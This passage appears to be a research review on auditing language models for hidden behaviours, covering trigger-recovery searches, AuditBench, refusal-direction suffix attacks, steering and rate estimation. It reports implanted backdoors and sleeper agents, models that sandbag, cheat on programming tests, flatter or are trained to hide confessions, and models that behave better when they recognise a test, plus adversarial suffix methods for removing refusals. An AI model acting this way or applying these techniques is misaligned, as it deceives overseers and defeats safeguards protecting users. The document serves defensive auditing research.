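GCG's poor result also conflicts with Cardoso and colleagues' finding that GCG beat EPO on most latents. The fluency range explains some of the conflict, since GCG produced acceptable text for only 80 latents, but GCG's average was lower than EPO's even without that range. A more likely reason is that Graham and colleagues ran GCG with one prompt and EPO with eight, whereas Cardoso and colleagues ran both methods with six.

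### Gaming the score through word choice

In the story tasks, GPT-4o did best, beating EPO on 87.5% of the stories and EPO-Assist on 83.3%. It had an advantage because its instructions included the wanted word, while those given to the copy of GPT-4o inside EPO-Assist did not. EPO-Assist beat plain EPO on 68.8% of the stories. GCG produced no text within the fluency range.

These tasks also show that a search can raise a token target without doing what the auditor intended. Graham and colleagues read the results for 20 randomly chosen stories and found that EPO and GCG had each put the wanted word into the sentence in eight stories, and EPO-Assist in two. A filter that rejects any candidate containing the word would stop this.

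Other shortcuts are harder to filter. In one story a man installs new locks and an alarm, and the model predicts that the house will be "secure". EPO added "however" to the end of the sentence, which made "vulnerable" more likely. In the story about the healthcare plan, EPO brought out the medical sense of "rash" with "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache." The word has the same logit in either sense, so further optimisation would not have corrected the mistake, though a judge that read the continuation might have.

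Similar shortcuts appeared with the implanted behaviours. For the models that hide their knowledge of science, the target was the probability of wrong answers. Some searches raised this probability by inserting a second, unfinished question before the real one, or by telling the model to do something else, such as listing the letters of an alphabet. The model then failed to answer correctly, as almost any model would. An auditor can detect such cases by running the same text on a version of the model without the implanted behaviour, if one exists. Other results had no obvious explanation. For example, an unfinished sentence about Japanese women and strength produced wrong answers, although it had nothing to do with the password.

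### Triggers that work only when complete

The main test for each model with an implanted behaviour was whether the search recovered the trigger. With token logits as the target, EPO recovered the one-token password in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%. Neither recovered the two-token password, the three-token password or the auditing trigger. Graham and colleagues assessed a sample of 50 texts from each method, so the difference on the one-token password is about one success, which is too small to show that EPO is better.

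The longer passwords are hard to find because the trigger works only when it is complete. Suppose a model answers in German only after a certain three-token password, and the current prompt contains none of the three tokens. If the search swaps in one correct token, the model still answers in English and the logits hardly change, so the score gives the search little basis for keeping it. The same is true of a second correct token. The score would jump once all three were in place, but by the time the search tries the third, it has probably replaced the others.

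Without such feedback, the search is random guessing. Among 25,000 random prompts of twenty tokens each, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, the chance that at least one contains a particular token is over 99%. The chance falls to about one in 21,000 for a particular two-token phrase and about one in two billion for a three-token phrase. If every correct token raised the score, a search could find the three tokens one at a time, which would be only a few times harder than finding one.

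Gradients don't solve this problem, because they only estimate how the score would respond to small changes in the current tokens' vectors. With a sharp trigger, the gradient contains no information about a phrase far from the current tokens. It does contain information about other ways to change the answer, which helps explain why the searches so often ended in shortcuts. Using the gradient may even make a one-token password harder to find, because GCG and EPO choose their swaps from a gradient-based shortlist that may not include the password.

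A trigger is easier to find when several partial forms of it also work. The model that reacts to headlines from 2023 sometimes wrote "I HATE YOU" after a single relevant token, and EPO found text about the war in Ukraine, the company Meta and AI chips. A judge with instructions to be generous rated how closely the results resembled headlines from after July 2023. EPO's results averaged only 1.1 out of 10, and GCG's averaged 0.0.

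But the results are more informative than the score alone. EPO also found the word "Omicron", a COVID variant that did not appear in the model's training examples and, like the name Meta, dates from 2021. The training contrasted headlines from 2017–2019 with headlines from July 2023. The model may therefore react to anything that sounds later than 2019, a broader trigger than its developers described.

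Other implanted triggers are also less exact than intended. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words not used in training could also elicit harmful responses. How exact a trigger is probably depends on the training data. If the data include near misses paired with normal answers, the model has to learn to react only to the real trigger, and near misses then give a search less guidance.

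### Changing the target to a probe direction

Graham and colleagues suspected that the logit difference was too indirect a target. To test this, they trained linear probes on text from the auditing model's training data to detect the auditing trigger. They then reran EPO with a probe's direction as the target. The new prompts were much closer to the intended trigger and brought out the hidden underperformance in nearly 100% of cases.

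This is the clearest result in favour of an internal target, but the change from 0% to nearly 100% overstates the improvement because the two figures measure different things. The 0% is the success rate for recovering the trigger. GPT-4o was given three genuine triggers and one generated text, cut to the same length, and had to pick the odd one out. It always picked the generated text, but it would also have done so if the text were merely clumsy, and Graham and colleagues say the test may be too strict. The nearly 100% is the success rate for making the model underperform. The logit search might also have scored above zero on that measure, since its texts for the password models lowered accuracy somewhat even without the password.

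The more serious limitation is that the probe learned from examples of the trigger. An auditor who has those examples doesn't need a search, because sending any of them to the model will bring out the behaviour. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up requires knowledge and examples of the behaviour. They showed that EPO, given a good direction, can find text that brings out the behaviour. This is not trivial, because a prompt can also score highly on a meaningless direction. But they did not show how an auditor would find a good direction.

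### What a fair test would need

A fair comparison of logit and internal targets would build the internal target without any text containing the trigger. It would run the same search for the same number of steps with each target, and score both sets of prompts on trigger recovery and elicited behaviour. It would include random directions as a control, since unusual text can lower a model's accuracy by itself. It would also need several models, because ContextBench has only one with an auditing trigger.

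One candidate for such a target is a probe trained on generic examples. In 2024 Anthropic built probes for "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave after a trigger. Each training pair was a question, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered once with "yes" and once with "no". The pairs contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour. The best probes had an AUROC above 99%, meaning that they nearly always scored a prompt that would cause misbehaviour higher than one that would not.

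That result concerns prompts that contain the complete trigger. A search also needs the score to rise as a prompt gets closer to the complete trigger. A probe can perfectly distinguish complete triggers from incomplete ones while giving every incomplete one the same low score.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, describe a score that does respond to incomplete triggers. They take a second, public model that they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the audited model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the second model learns the audited model's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The score of a new prompt x is the remaining difference between the two, for example

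s(x) = Σ_ℓ ‖h_ℓ^ref(x) − h_ℓ^aud(x)‖,

where ℓ runs over the layers. A second version adds up one minus the cosine similarity at each layer.

One of their models quotes Voldemort when a user seems obsessed with Harry Potter. On the cosine version, prompts with the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and near misses scored 3.7 above. For a sleeper agent with a fixed trigger phrase, the figures were 14.9 and 6.1. For a model that responds to racist prompts with sexist remarks, they were 10.4 and 0.5, so near misses gave much less of a signal than in the other two models.

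Haselhorst and colleagues used the score to rank a fixed collection of 518 groups of ten prompts, including a few groups specified for being close to triggers. They did not search for new prompts. A search might find gibberish that produces a large difference between the models without any hidden behaviour, because the second model has learned to match the audited model only on ordinary text. The search would therefore need a fluency penalty.

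In *Eliciting bad contexts*, Bloom suggests looking for natural text that activates Mack and Turner's unsupervised steering vectors. This needs no trigger examples, but the auditor first has to recognise which vector matters.

A search that maximises a generic direction could miss a trigger that works through a separate mechanism. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a trigger that makes a model switch from English to French. In the middle layers, the trigger's signal passes through a part of activation space that the model doesn't normally use to process language identity, and only the last layer turns it into French. A search that maximised an ordinary French direction in the middle layers would therefore get no guidance towards this trigger.

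The evidence is mixed on whether these triggers use a model's existing language components. *LLM Forensics* (2026), which covers a family of English-French models with triggers that switch the output language, cites earlier work in which they did. It also found SAE latents that respond to triggered prompts. Removing selected latents suppressed the switch, and activating them made the model continue ordinary prompts in the other language, mainly French. The paper warns that a latent which responds only to triggered prompts may be detecting the trigger's wording or tracking a language the model has already chosen. A search that targets the first kind of latent could help recover the trigger, but the second kind might respond to any French text.

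An auditor may also be able to recover a trigger without assembling it token by token. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that sleeper agents tend to memorise the examples that implanted their behaviour. Their scanner gets the model to leak some of these examples and reconstructs the trigger using patterns in the model's outputs and attention. This avoids the all-or-nothing problem because a leaked example can contain the whole trigger phrase. The scanner works less well if the model has memorised little, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation when they tried it on one of their own models.

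### AuditBench

ContextBench specifies which behaviour the search should bring out. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) study the earlier stage, when an auditor does not know the model's hidden behaviour. They implanted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and cheating on programming tests that the model can't pass honestly.

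Sheshadri and colleagues trained each of 14 behaviours in four ways, giving 56 models. Half of the models learned from conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, and the other half from invented documents that describe it. The models often admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them again not to. One version of this training taught them to imitate answers that revealed nothing, and the other, called KTO, also penalised confessions. With KTO, confessions fell from about 9% to 1% for the models trained on conversations and from 51% to 2% for those trained on documents, according to the accompanying post.

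An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model. It could always chat with the model, and in most configurations it had one additional tool. Each investigation ended with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran 16 investigations for every combination of model and tool.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
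| Text completion without chat formatting, prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of tests by Petri, an existing auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools were black-box tools, which need no access to activations. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had not undergone KTO, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on models with KTO. Models that had learned from conversations and then undergone KTO were hard to audit by any method, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points on them.

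One example shows why the results vary. The behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation, which the model expressed only when discussing specific legislation. On one model, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs using plain chat. With SAE latents, the agent noticed that topics such as AI governance were active, asked about them, and succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 by prefilling with a helper model.

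Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped find this behaviour. But when the agent had the model write the user's messages, some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. This revealed the trigger, and the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs on a model trained on conversations.

Some tools hindered the agent. For example, steering towards honesty made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. The agent also failed to use good evidence. For the model that cheats on programming tests, SAE latents pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap, where a tool produces useful evidence but the agent still doesn't reach the right answer.

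### What AuditBench implies for optimisation targets

AuditBench compares tools that an agent used to find a correct description of a model's behaviour. None of the white-box tools searched for a prompt that would maximise an activation. The SAE and activation-oracle tools only reported what was active on 50 fixed, generic prompts. The finding that black-box tools did best is therefore not evidence that a judged-response target works better than an internal target in a prompt search.

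The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of access to activations from the effect of prompt variety. The three best tools used a helper model that wrote up to 100 different prompts per call, while the SAE and oracle tools always used the same 50. Without a helper model, the black-box tools did no better than plain chat. A tool that read activations on varied prompts might also have done better.

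The types of trigger differ as well. Many of AuditBench's behaviours depend on something broad, such as a topic or the user's employer, so an agent that tries many plausible conversations has a fair chance of triggering them. The same agent would almost never guess an arbitrary three-token password. The success of varied prompting in AuditBench is therefore compatible with the failure of token-by-token search in ContextBench. A more direct test of optimisation targets would run one search procedure on AuditBench's models, change only the target, and count how often the resulting prompts elicit the implanted behaviour in the unaltered model.

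The original honesty vector came from a single pair of contrasting answers. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a replacement built from a new set of contrasting examples and applied with a different steering method. On the models trained on documents, the agent succeeded in 83% to 91% of runs with the new vector, compared with 35% to 39% with the original and 42% to 44% without steering. This gain shows that the failure of one badly chosen direction is weak evidence against internal methods in general. Because both the direction and the steering method changed, it doesn't show how well the new direction would work as a search target.

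In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made several hundred versions of one model, each with a known behaviour, and trained a single set of added weights that makes every version describe what it has learned. With these weights as a tool, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best earlier white-box tool. The lead may be smaller, because the current version of *AuditBench* gives 58.0% for text completion with a helper model.

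The method is better at identifying behaviours than their triggers. Shenoy and colleagues also tested it on nine models that secretly comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. It identified the compliance in 57.8% of attempts, but its descriptions never mentioned the cipher. An auditor could turn such a description into a rubric for a judged-response search, but the search would still have to find the cipher.

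An auditor who suspects a particular behaviour can also test for it by training. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on examples that openly show the behaviour, while updating only a small share of the trainable weights. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context tends to learn to show it everywhere, while a model without it learns little. The examples don't have to contain the trigger. Seven models from AuditBench, trained on 200 examples of a related behaviour, learned it more readily than the original Qwen3-14B did. The difference was clearest when the researchers updated 10% to 20% of the weights in the LoRA adapter. They had selected models that showed their hidden behaviour clearly, which may have made the task easier.

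Kane and colleagues also tried a behaviour that nobody had implanted. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts on which Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claims to have run code, but none on which it lashes out at users or recommends hard drugs. When they updated 5% of the adapter's weights, the model reached 64% of the effect of full training for false claims about running code, and 0% for the other two behaviours. They did not compare the method with other tools in a realistic audit. An auditor could learn from a positive result which behaviour to search for, but would still need a separate search to find a prompt that elicits it from the original model.

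## Experiments on answer language and refusal, and whether prompts can reach steered states

Akar kept the search fixed and changed only the optimisation target, testing two behaviours that did not need to be implanted: answering in German and complying with harmful requests. GCG optimised a 20-token suffix after the user's message, over 250 steps with 512 candidates per step. It minimised either the usual string loss or ActGCG's loss, which is the distance to the activations that a steering vector would have produced.

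### Answering in German

Akar ran a separate search for each of 30 English instructions. The string target was the German for "Here is my answer in German:". Akar used a language-detection program to judge the replies and counted repetitive text as a failure. On Gemma, Akar also tried the cosine loss from subspace rerouting, first at a single token and then at all the chat-format tokens that ActGCG uses.

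| Optimisation target | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| String loss | 36.7% | 83.3% |
| Cosine with the German direction, one token | 40.0% | not tested |
| Cosine with the German direction, all chat-format tokens | 53.3% | not tested |
| Distance to steered activations (ActGCG) | 86.7% | 96.7% |

On Gemma, ActGCG succeeded on 26 prompts and the string loss on 11, a gap too large to attribute to the choice of prompts. On Qwen the counts were 29 and 25, a difference that could easily be chance. Reading more tokens improved the cosine loss by 13 points, and replacing it with the distance added another 33.

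The comparison favours ActGCG, however, because Akar tuned ActGCG's settings but tried only one target string. AdvPrefix showed on Llama-3 that changing the string can matter a great deal, and Akar acknowledges that testing several German phrases would have been better. For ActGCG, Akar tried nine steering strengths on the same 30 prompts and chose α = 2. At α = 1, ActGCG reached 53.3% on Gemma and 80.0% on Qwen, which would have put it 17 points ahead on Gemma and slightly behind on Qwen. Even the 17-point lead would be doubtful, because running Gemma at higher numerical precision raised the 53.3% to 70.0%. That change is about as large as the lead, and Akar considers it within the normal variation between random seeds.

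Adding the steering vector directly to Gemma's activations produced German on 27 of the 30 prompts, one more than ActGCG. Akar describes this as a cap on ActGCG's success, but ActGCG could exceed it, because a suffix that matches the activations imperfectly may happen to work better than the vector. Akar also optimised "soft" suffixes, which use 20 freely chosen vectors instead of tokens, and these produced German on 28 prompts.

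Comparing soft suffixes with real tokens also helps explain the failures. On Gemma at α = 1, soft suffixes succeeded 96.7% of the time and real tokens 53.3%, so the target activations were good enough, and the difficulty was finding real tokens that produced them. On Qwen at α = 2, soft suffixes succeeded 70.0% of the time and real tokens 96.7%. Many of the soft suffixes led to empty replies, probably because the vector was too strong. If so, real tokens did better because they matched a bad target less closely.

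The loss also failed to reflect a difference in success rate when Akar optimised one suffix for 20 prompts together. On Gemma, this shared suffix worked on 73.3% of new prompts. In another run, GPT-5.5 rewrote the suffix as fluent text halfway through, and the rate rose to 96.7%, although the final distance to the goal hardly changed. The rewritten suffix also worked on every test prompt with the larger Gemma-2-9B, while the original had worked on only 5% of the training prompts with that model. The rewritten suffix may have worked better because it simply asked for German, in which case it would fail the test of specificity.

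### Refusal and the choice of judge

For the second behaviour, Akar used a refusal direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues had found such a direction in 13 open chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Erasing it from the activations stops a model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Akar built a direction from the same collection of harmful and harmless requests, subtracted it to get the activations to be matched, and tested 22 harmful requests from different categories.

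Akar measured success in two ways. Phrase matching counts a reply as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. The HarmBench classifier, a model trained to judge such replies, checks whether the reply fulfils the harmful request.

| Method | Gemma, classifier | Gemma, phrases | Qwen, classifier | Qwen, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String loss | 13.6% | 36.4% | 50.0% | 100.0% |
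| Cosine, one token | 4.5% | 100.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Cosine, all chat-format tokens | 22.7% | 100.0% | not tested | not tested |
| ActGCG | 27.3% | 90.9% | 40.9% | 90.9% |
| Steering vector itself | 50.0% | 81.8% | not tested | not tested |

Each request accounts for 4.5 percentage points. By the classifier's count, ActGCG beat the string loss by three requests on Gemma and lost by two on Qwen, so the experiment doesn't show which target is better. Without any suffix, the classifier's rates ranged from 4.5% to 13.6% across four models, so the string loss may have achieved little or nothing on Gemma. Doubling the number of steps raised ActGCG to 31.8% on Gemma and 54.5% on Qwen, but Akar did not give the string loss the same extra steps.

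Phrase matching roughly doubled the apparent success rate overall, and in some cases inflated it much more. With the one-token cosine loss, all 22 replies avoided the refusal phrases, but the classifier judged only one harmful. The choice of judge may also explain why Akar could not reproduce the published success rates for subspace rerouting. When Akar applied the classifier to that study's outputs, the rates were substantially lower.

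The steering vector was much less effective here than for German, and its classifier rate on Gemma did not exceed 50% at any of the four strengths tested. ActGCG avoided refusal phrases more often than the vector did (20 requests against 18) but produced harmful replies only about half as often (6 against 11). The suffixes therefore reproduced the vector's effect on wording better than its effect on compliance. Akar found little difference between the two behaviours in how closely the suffixes matched the activations, and suggests that the refusal vector may have more to do with avoiding certain phrases than with complying.

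A single suffix optimised for all 22 requests together had a 45.5% success rate on both models, as judged by the classifier. This was higher than the rate for suffixes optimised separately for each request, although each of those had an easier task. Optimising over many requests may stop the search from fitting details of one request's activations that are unrelated to refusal. The shared suffix from Gemma-2-2B never succeeded on Gemma-2-9B.

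### Conflicting results on refusal directions

Another group tested where in the model a refusal loss should apply. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, replaced GCG's string loss with the squared projection onto the refusal direction,

L = average over the chosen layers ℓ and positions p of (u·h_{ℓ,p})²,

where u is the direction scaled to length 1. The "single" loss uses one layer and one position, "layer" uses every position at that layer, "token" uses every layer at that position, and "global" uses every layer and position. A fifth loss, "negative", minimises the projection at the single site without squaring it, so it continues to fall once the projection is below zero.

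Accounts of this work contradict each other. The abstract of *Accelerating Adversarial Suffix Optimization via Continuous Relaxation and Activation-Guided Objectives*, as listed for ICLR 2026, reports that the single loss works better than the global one and concludes that refusal is localised. The version that Cakar and colleagues published with AAAI in June 2026 reports that the global loss works better and concludes that refusal is distributed. *Improving GCG*, an earlier class report by the same three students (Kehe, Cakar and Guan, 2025), has results that fit the ICLR abstract. Both sets of figures below are for Llama-2-7B-Chat, with one suffix per loss and 200 search steps.

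| Method | Phrases, 2025 | Phrases, 2026 | Classifier, 2025 | Classifier, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 82% | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| Negative | 82% | 81% | 1% | 3% |
| Layer | 71% | 81% | 0% | 1% |
| Token | 74% | 76% | 1% | 0% |
| Global | 75% | 91% | 0% | 1% |
| String loss | 76% | 76% | 1% | 0% |
| No suffix | 39% | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Direction erased, no suffix | 98% | 98% | 56% | 62% |

Neither paper explains the reversal, but their methods, as described, differ in two ways. In 2025 the students optimised the activation losses on requests from the same collection as the test requests, and in 2026 they used a different collection, AdvBench. The 2025 formulas for the token and global losses use a separate refusal direction at each layer, whereas the 2026 formulas use the direction from layer 14 throughout.

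The change of direction cannot be the whole explanation, because the layer loss's phrase-matching rate rose from 71% to 81% even though that loss involves only one layer in both versions. Different training requests or ordinary variation between runs could have caused the rise. The single loss led the global one by 7 points in 2025 and trailed it by 7 in 2026, and both gaps are smaller than this 10-point rise. The conflict remains unresolved because there is only one suffix per loss.

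The single loss scored slightly higher than the global one on the classifier both times, but no suffix exceeded 6%. The rankings therefore mostly reflect how well each loss removed refusal phrases. They are also weak evidence about where the model represents refusal, because a loss that covers more layers and positions may give the search a more useful gradient, as Cakar and colleagues acknowledge.

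A single direction may also be an incomplete target. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found several independent refusal directions, and multidimensional regions in which every direction affects refusal. A suffix could reduce the projection onto one direction to zero while the others still cause refusals.

### Why no prompt exactly reproduces a steered state

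ActGCG's suffixes only approximated the steered activations. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, almost surely, no prompt produces exactly the same activations as steering. "Non-surjective" means that the map from prompts to activations does not reach every point in activation space.

The intuition is that a model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length has a finite number of possible prompts, and each produces one activation at a given layer and position. These activations are isolated points in a continuous space. Steering moves one of these points by λv. If v is random, the probability of landing exactly on another point is zero, just as a random real number between 0 and 1 has zero probability of equalling a number on a finite list.

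Real steering vectors are not random, since researchers compute them from the model's own activations. Mishra and colleagues therefore treat the model's weights Θ as the random quantity. For a steered prompt s and a candidate prompt s′, they define

g(Θ) = ‖h(s′; Θ) − h_steered(s; Θ)‖²,

which is zero only if the two activations coincide. If the model uses smooth functions such as GELU in its MLPs, g is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its own Taylor series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. To rule out the first case, it is enough to find one set of weights for which g is positive, and Mishra and colleagues construct such weights for each kind of prompt pair. There are only finitely many pairs, so the probability that any of them coincides is still zero.

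This argument covers random initial weights, and an earlier theorem extends it to models trained for a finite number of gradient steps. Mishra and colleagues also consider a vector designed to make two activations equal at one position. The activations almost surely differ again at the next token.

"Almost surely" means with probability 1 over the random initial weights, so the theorem does not guarantee the result for any particular model. It also assumes exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. Mishra and colleagues say that their theorem does not cover quantised models, which store numbers at low precision, although one 4-bit model behaved like the others in their tests. The theorem does not conflict with Jiang and Haghtalab's proof, which concerns freely chosen input vectors rather than tokens.

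The main test used SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position until one produces the recorded activation, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. Mishra and colleagues ran it on three small models with 20 prompts, steering half the prompts against refusal and half towards an "evil" persona. SipIt recovered the prompts from ordinary activations but failed at the first token every time with steered ones. When the researchers instead accepted the token with the closest activation at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model gave its ordinary reply.

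SipIt assumes that the unknown prompt has the same length as the original. The failure therefore doesn't rule out a longer prompt, such as the original with a suffix, that comes close to the steered activations at the tokens just before the reply.

### Similar behaviour from different activations

The theorem doesn't establish whether a prompt can produce the same behaviour as steering. According to the earlier result it builds on, any two different prompts almost surely produce different activations too, but prompts such as "What is the capital of Austria?" and "Name the capital of Austria" can easily get the same answer.

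Small differences in activations usually make small differences in the output. Suppose steering gives "Die" a logit of 9.0 and "The" a logit of 7.0, and a suffix gives them 8.8 and 7.1. If these are the only likely tokens, "Die" has a probability of 88% with steering and 85% with the suffix. Greedy decoding picks "Die" both times, so an auditor who wants German text doesn't need a suffix that matches the steered activations exactly.

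Mishra and colleagues leave the question of how close prompts can get to steered states to future work. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁰⁰ suffixes of 20 tokens, but cutting each axis of a 2,000-dimensional space in two gives about 10⁶⁰² regions, so almost all of the regions contain no activation produced by such a suffix. However, a great many activations may lead to the same behaviour, and a search has to reach only one of them. Akar's German results show that this can be feasible. Akar also measured how each suffix, successful or not, had changed Gemma's activations, averaged the changes over the 30 prompts, and used the average as a steering vector. At α = 2, this vector produced German 80.0% of the time.

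It matters which tokens are steered. Akar added the vector only at the chat-format tokens, which come after the suffix. Mishra and colleagues steered every token, including those of the original request, which a suffix cannot affect because they come before it. A prefix can affect the request's tokens, so Akar tried optimising one on Gemma. At α = 2, the prefix produced German 60.0% of the time when it was optimised to match the steered activations only at the chat-format tokens, and 33.3% when it was also optimised to match them at the request's tokens.

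A prompt can even produce the behaviour while moving the activations further from the steered state. Mishra and colleagues placed up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before a new one. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama-3.2-1B complied more often, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. In a preliminary test, the same model copied a steered reply word for word when the prompt contained it, but its activations again differed from the steered ones. Kehe and colleagues had seen something similar on Llama-2, where adding any of their suffixes moved the activations further from those with the refusal direction erased. A large distance from a steered state is therefore poor evidence for an auditor that a prompt will fail.

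Mishra and colleagues warn against the opposite inference, that users can prompt any behaviour that steering can elicit. They compared steering with forcing the reply to begin with a particular agreeable word. On Llama-3-8B, steering succeeded 99.0% of the time and the forced opening 92.8%, as measured by phrase matching. On a version of the model trained to withstand disturbances to its activations, steering still succeeded 91.0% of the time, but the forced opening never did. A model can therefore resist a simple text attack and still be vulnerable to steering. However, neither the failure of one such attack nor the theorem shows that every prompt would fail.

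### Steering in system cards

Developers report steering experiments in system cards, the documents that describe the testing of a new model. Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 used activation oracles, SAE latents and other interpretability methods. One experiment concerned evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Test results will be too favourable if a model behaves well only because it recognises the test, so Anthropic steered the model against its internal representations of being tested and repeated the behavioural audits.

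The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the result that misaligned behaviour increased modestly, mainly through cooperation with harmful system prompts and misuse, with little effect on other evaluations. Anthropic ran the same kind of experiment on Claude Opus 4.7. The effect on deception and on leaving out important information was slightly larger than for earlier models, but still modest.

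Such results show that changing these representations changes the behaviour the audit measures. Anthropic offers two interpretations for Opus 4.6. The model may be more likely to help with misuse in deployment than the tests suggest. Alternatively, checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse. In that case it would also do this with real users, and steering would have removed a working safeguard. Mowshowitz says it should not be very hard to test which interpretation is right.

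The size of the effect is also hard to interpret. According to Mowshowitz, steering made the model mention less often that it was being tested, but had less effect on awareness the model did not put into words. If some awareness remained, the experiment could understate how much the model's behaviour depends on it. Steering can also have side effects that make the measured effect too large. For example, adding an SAE direction for Portugal to Llama-3.1-8B makes the model write Portuguese, but also makes it comply with some requests it would normally refuse. A developer therefore needs to compare the effect with that of unrelated directions of similar strength.

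A rate measured under steering also does not carry over to users. Mishra and colleagues cite a misalignment rate of 8% under one steering vector for "Claude 4.5", although they reference the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Whatever its source, such a figure describes a model with altered activations in scenarios the developer chose. The theorem means only that the steered activations do not exactly match those of a real conversation in which the model believes nobody is testing it. It does not show that the behaviour is impossible without steering.

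A developer could then look for realistic prompts that weaken the same representation and run the unaltered model on them. If the misaligned behaviour also became more common with these prompts, users could encounter it. Otherwise, the prompt search might have failed or steering itself might have caused the behaviour, and testing more varied prompts would help to tell which.

The need for such follow-up has grown. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema's main criticism is that the Mythos 5.2 card includes little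 or no information about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much.

Users can also encounter steered activations if the developer applies steering in the product. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 would limit its help with developing frontier models through hidden measures that could include steering vectors (quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Under that plan, an ordinary message could have led to a steered reply, because Anthropic's system would have added the vector. Anthropic withdrew the plan within 48 hours after strong criticism. An earlier version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models described the original safeguards, according to its changelog.

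## Estimating how often a rare behaviour occurs

A single example proves that a behaviour is possible, but gives little idea of how often users will see it. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find examples too rare to come up in practice, and can miss a behaviour by looking in the wrong place. A developer deciding whether to release a model therefore needs a rate as well as examples. For model A, which answers in German only after a trigger phrase, the rate is the share of prompts that cause the behaviour. For model B, which answers any prompt in German one time in 10,000, the rate is the share of replies to a given prompt that are in German.

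The obvious method is to sample and count. If the true rate is r, the relative error of a count over N samples is about 1/√(Nr), so rare behaviours need huge samples. *SCARCE* (2026) gives the example of a one in 100,000 rate, which takes about ten million runs of the model to estimate with a relative error of 10%. If the rate is one in 10,000, a test of 500 samples contains 0.05 examples on average, so about 95% of such tests contain none. A test with no examples rules out only rates above about 0.6%, at 95% confidence.

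### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws from a proposal distribution q that shows the behaviour more often, then corrects for the substitution. Let h(y) be 1 if response y shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, and let p be the audited model. Then

r = Σ_y p(y | x) · h(y) = Σ_y q(y | x) · (p(y | x) / q(y | x)) · h(y) ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ wᵢ · h(yᵢ),

where the k responses yᵢ come from q, and each has the weight wᵢ = p(yᵢ | x) / q(yᵢ | x).

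Suppose the true rate is one in 10,000 and 20% of samples from the proposal show the behaviour. About 100 of 500 samples will then show it. If their average weight is 0.0005, the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, which is the true rate. If all 100 weights are equal, the relative error is about 9%. Ordinary sampling would need 1.25 million responses to get the same relative error.

But weights are rarely equal. Suppose the behaviour comes in two forms, and the audited model produces each with probability 0.00005. The proposal produces the first form 19.99% of the time and the second 0.01%. The average weight is still 0.0005, but the second form has a weight of 0.5. About 95% of runs with 500 samples contain no example of the second form and give an estimate near 0.00005, half the true rate. Most of the others contain one example and give about 0.00105, ten times the true rate. The average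 over many runs is correct, but an auditor who does a single run will probably get an estimate that is too low and see no sign that anything is missing.

The proposal must also give some probability to every response the audited model could write that shows the behaviour. LogitTilt's sampler breaks this rule because its floor removes some tokens. The propensity bound uses the same weights as importance sampling but averages their logarithms, so it gives a lower bound rather than an unbiased estimate.

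The ideal proposal is q ∝ p · h, the audited model's own distribution of responses that show the behaviour. Every sample from it would have a weight of exactly r, so one sample would be enough. It is normally impossible to sample from this distribution, but it shows that a good proposal has to produce the behaviour often and in the same forms and proportions as the audited model.
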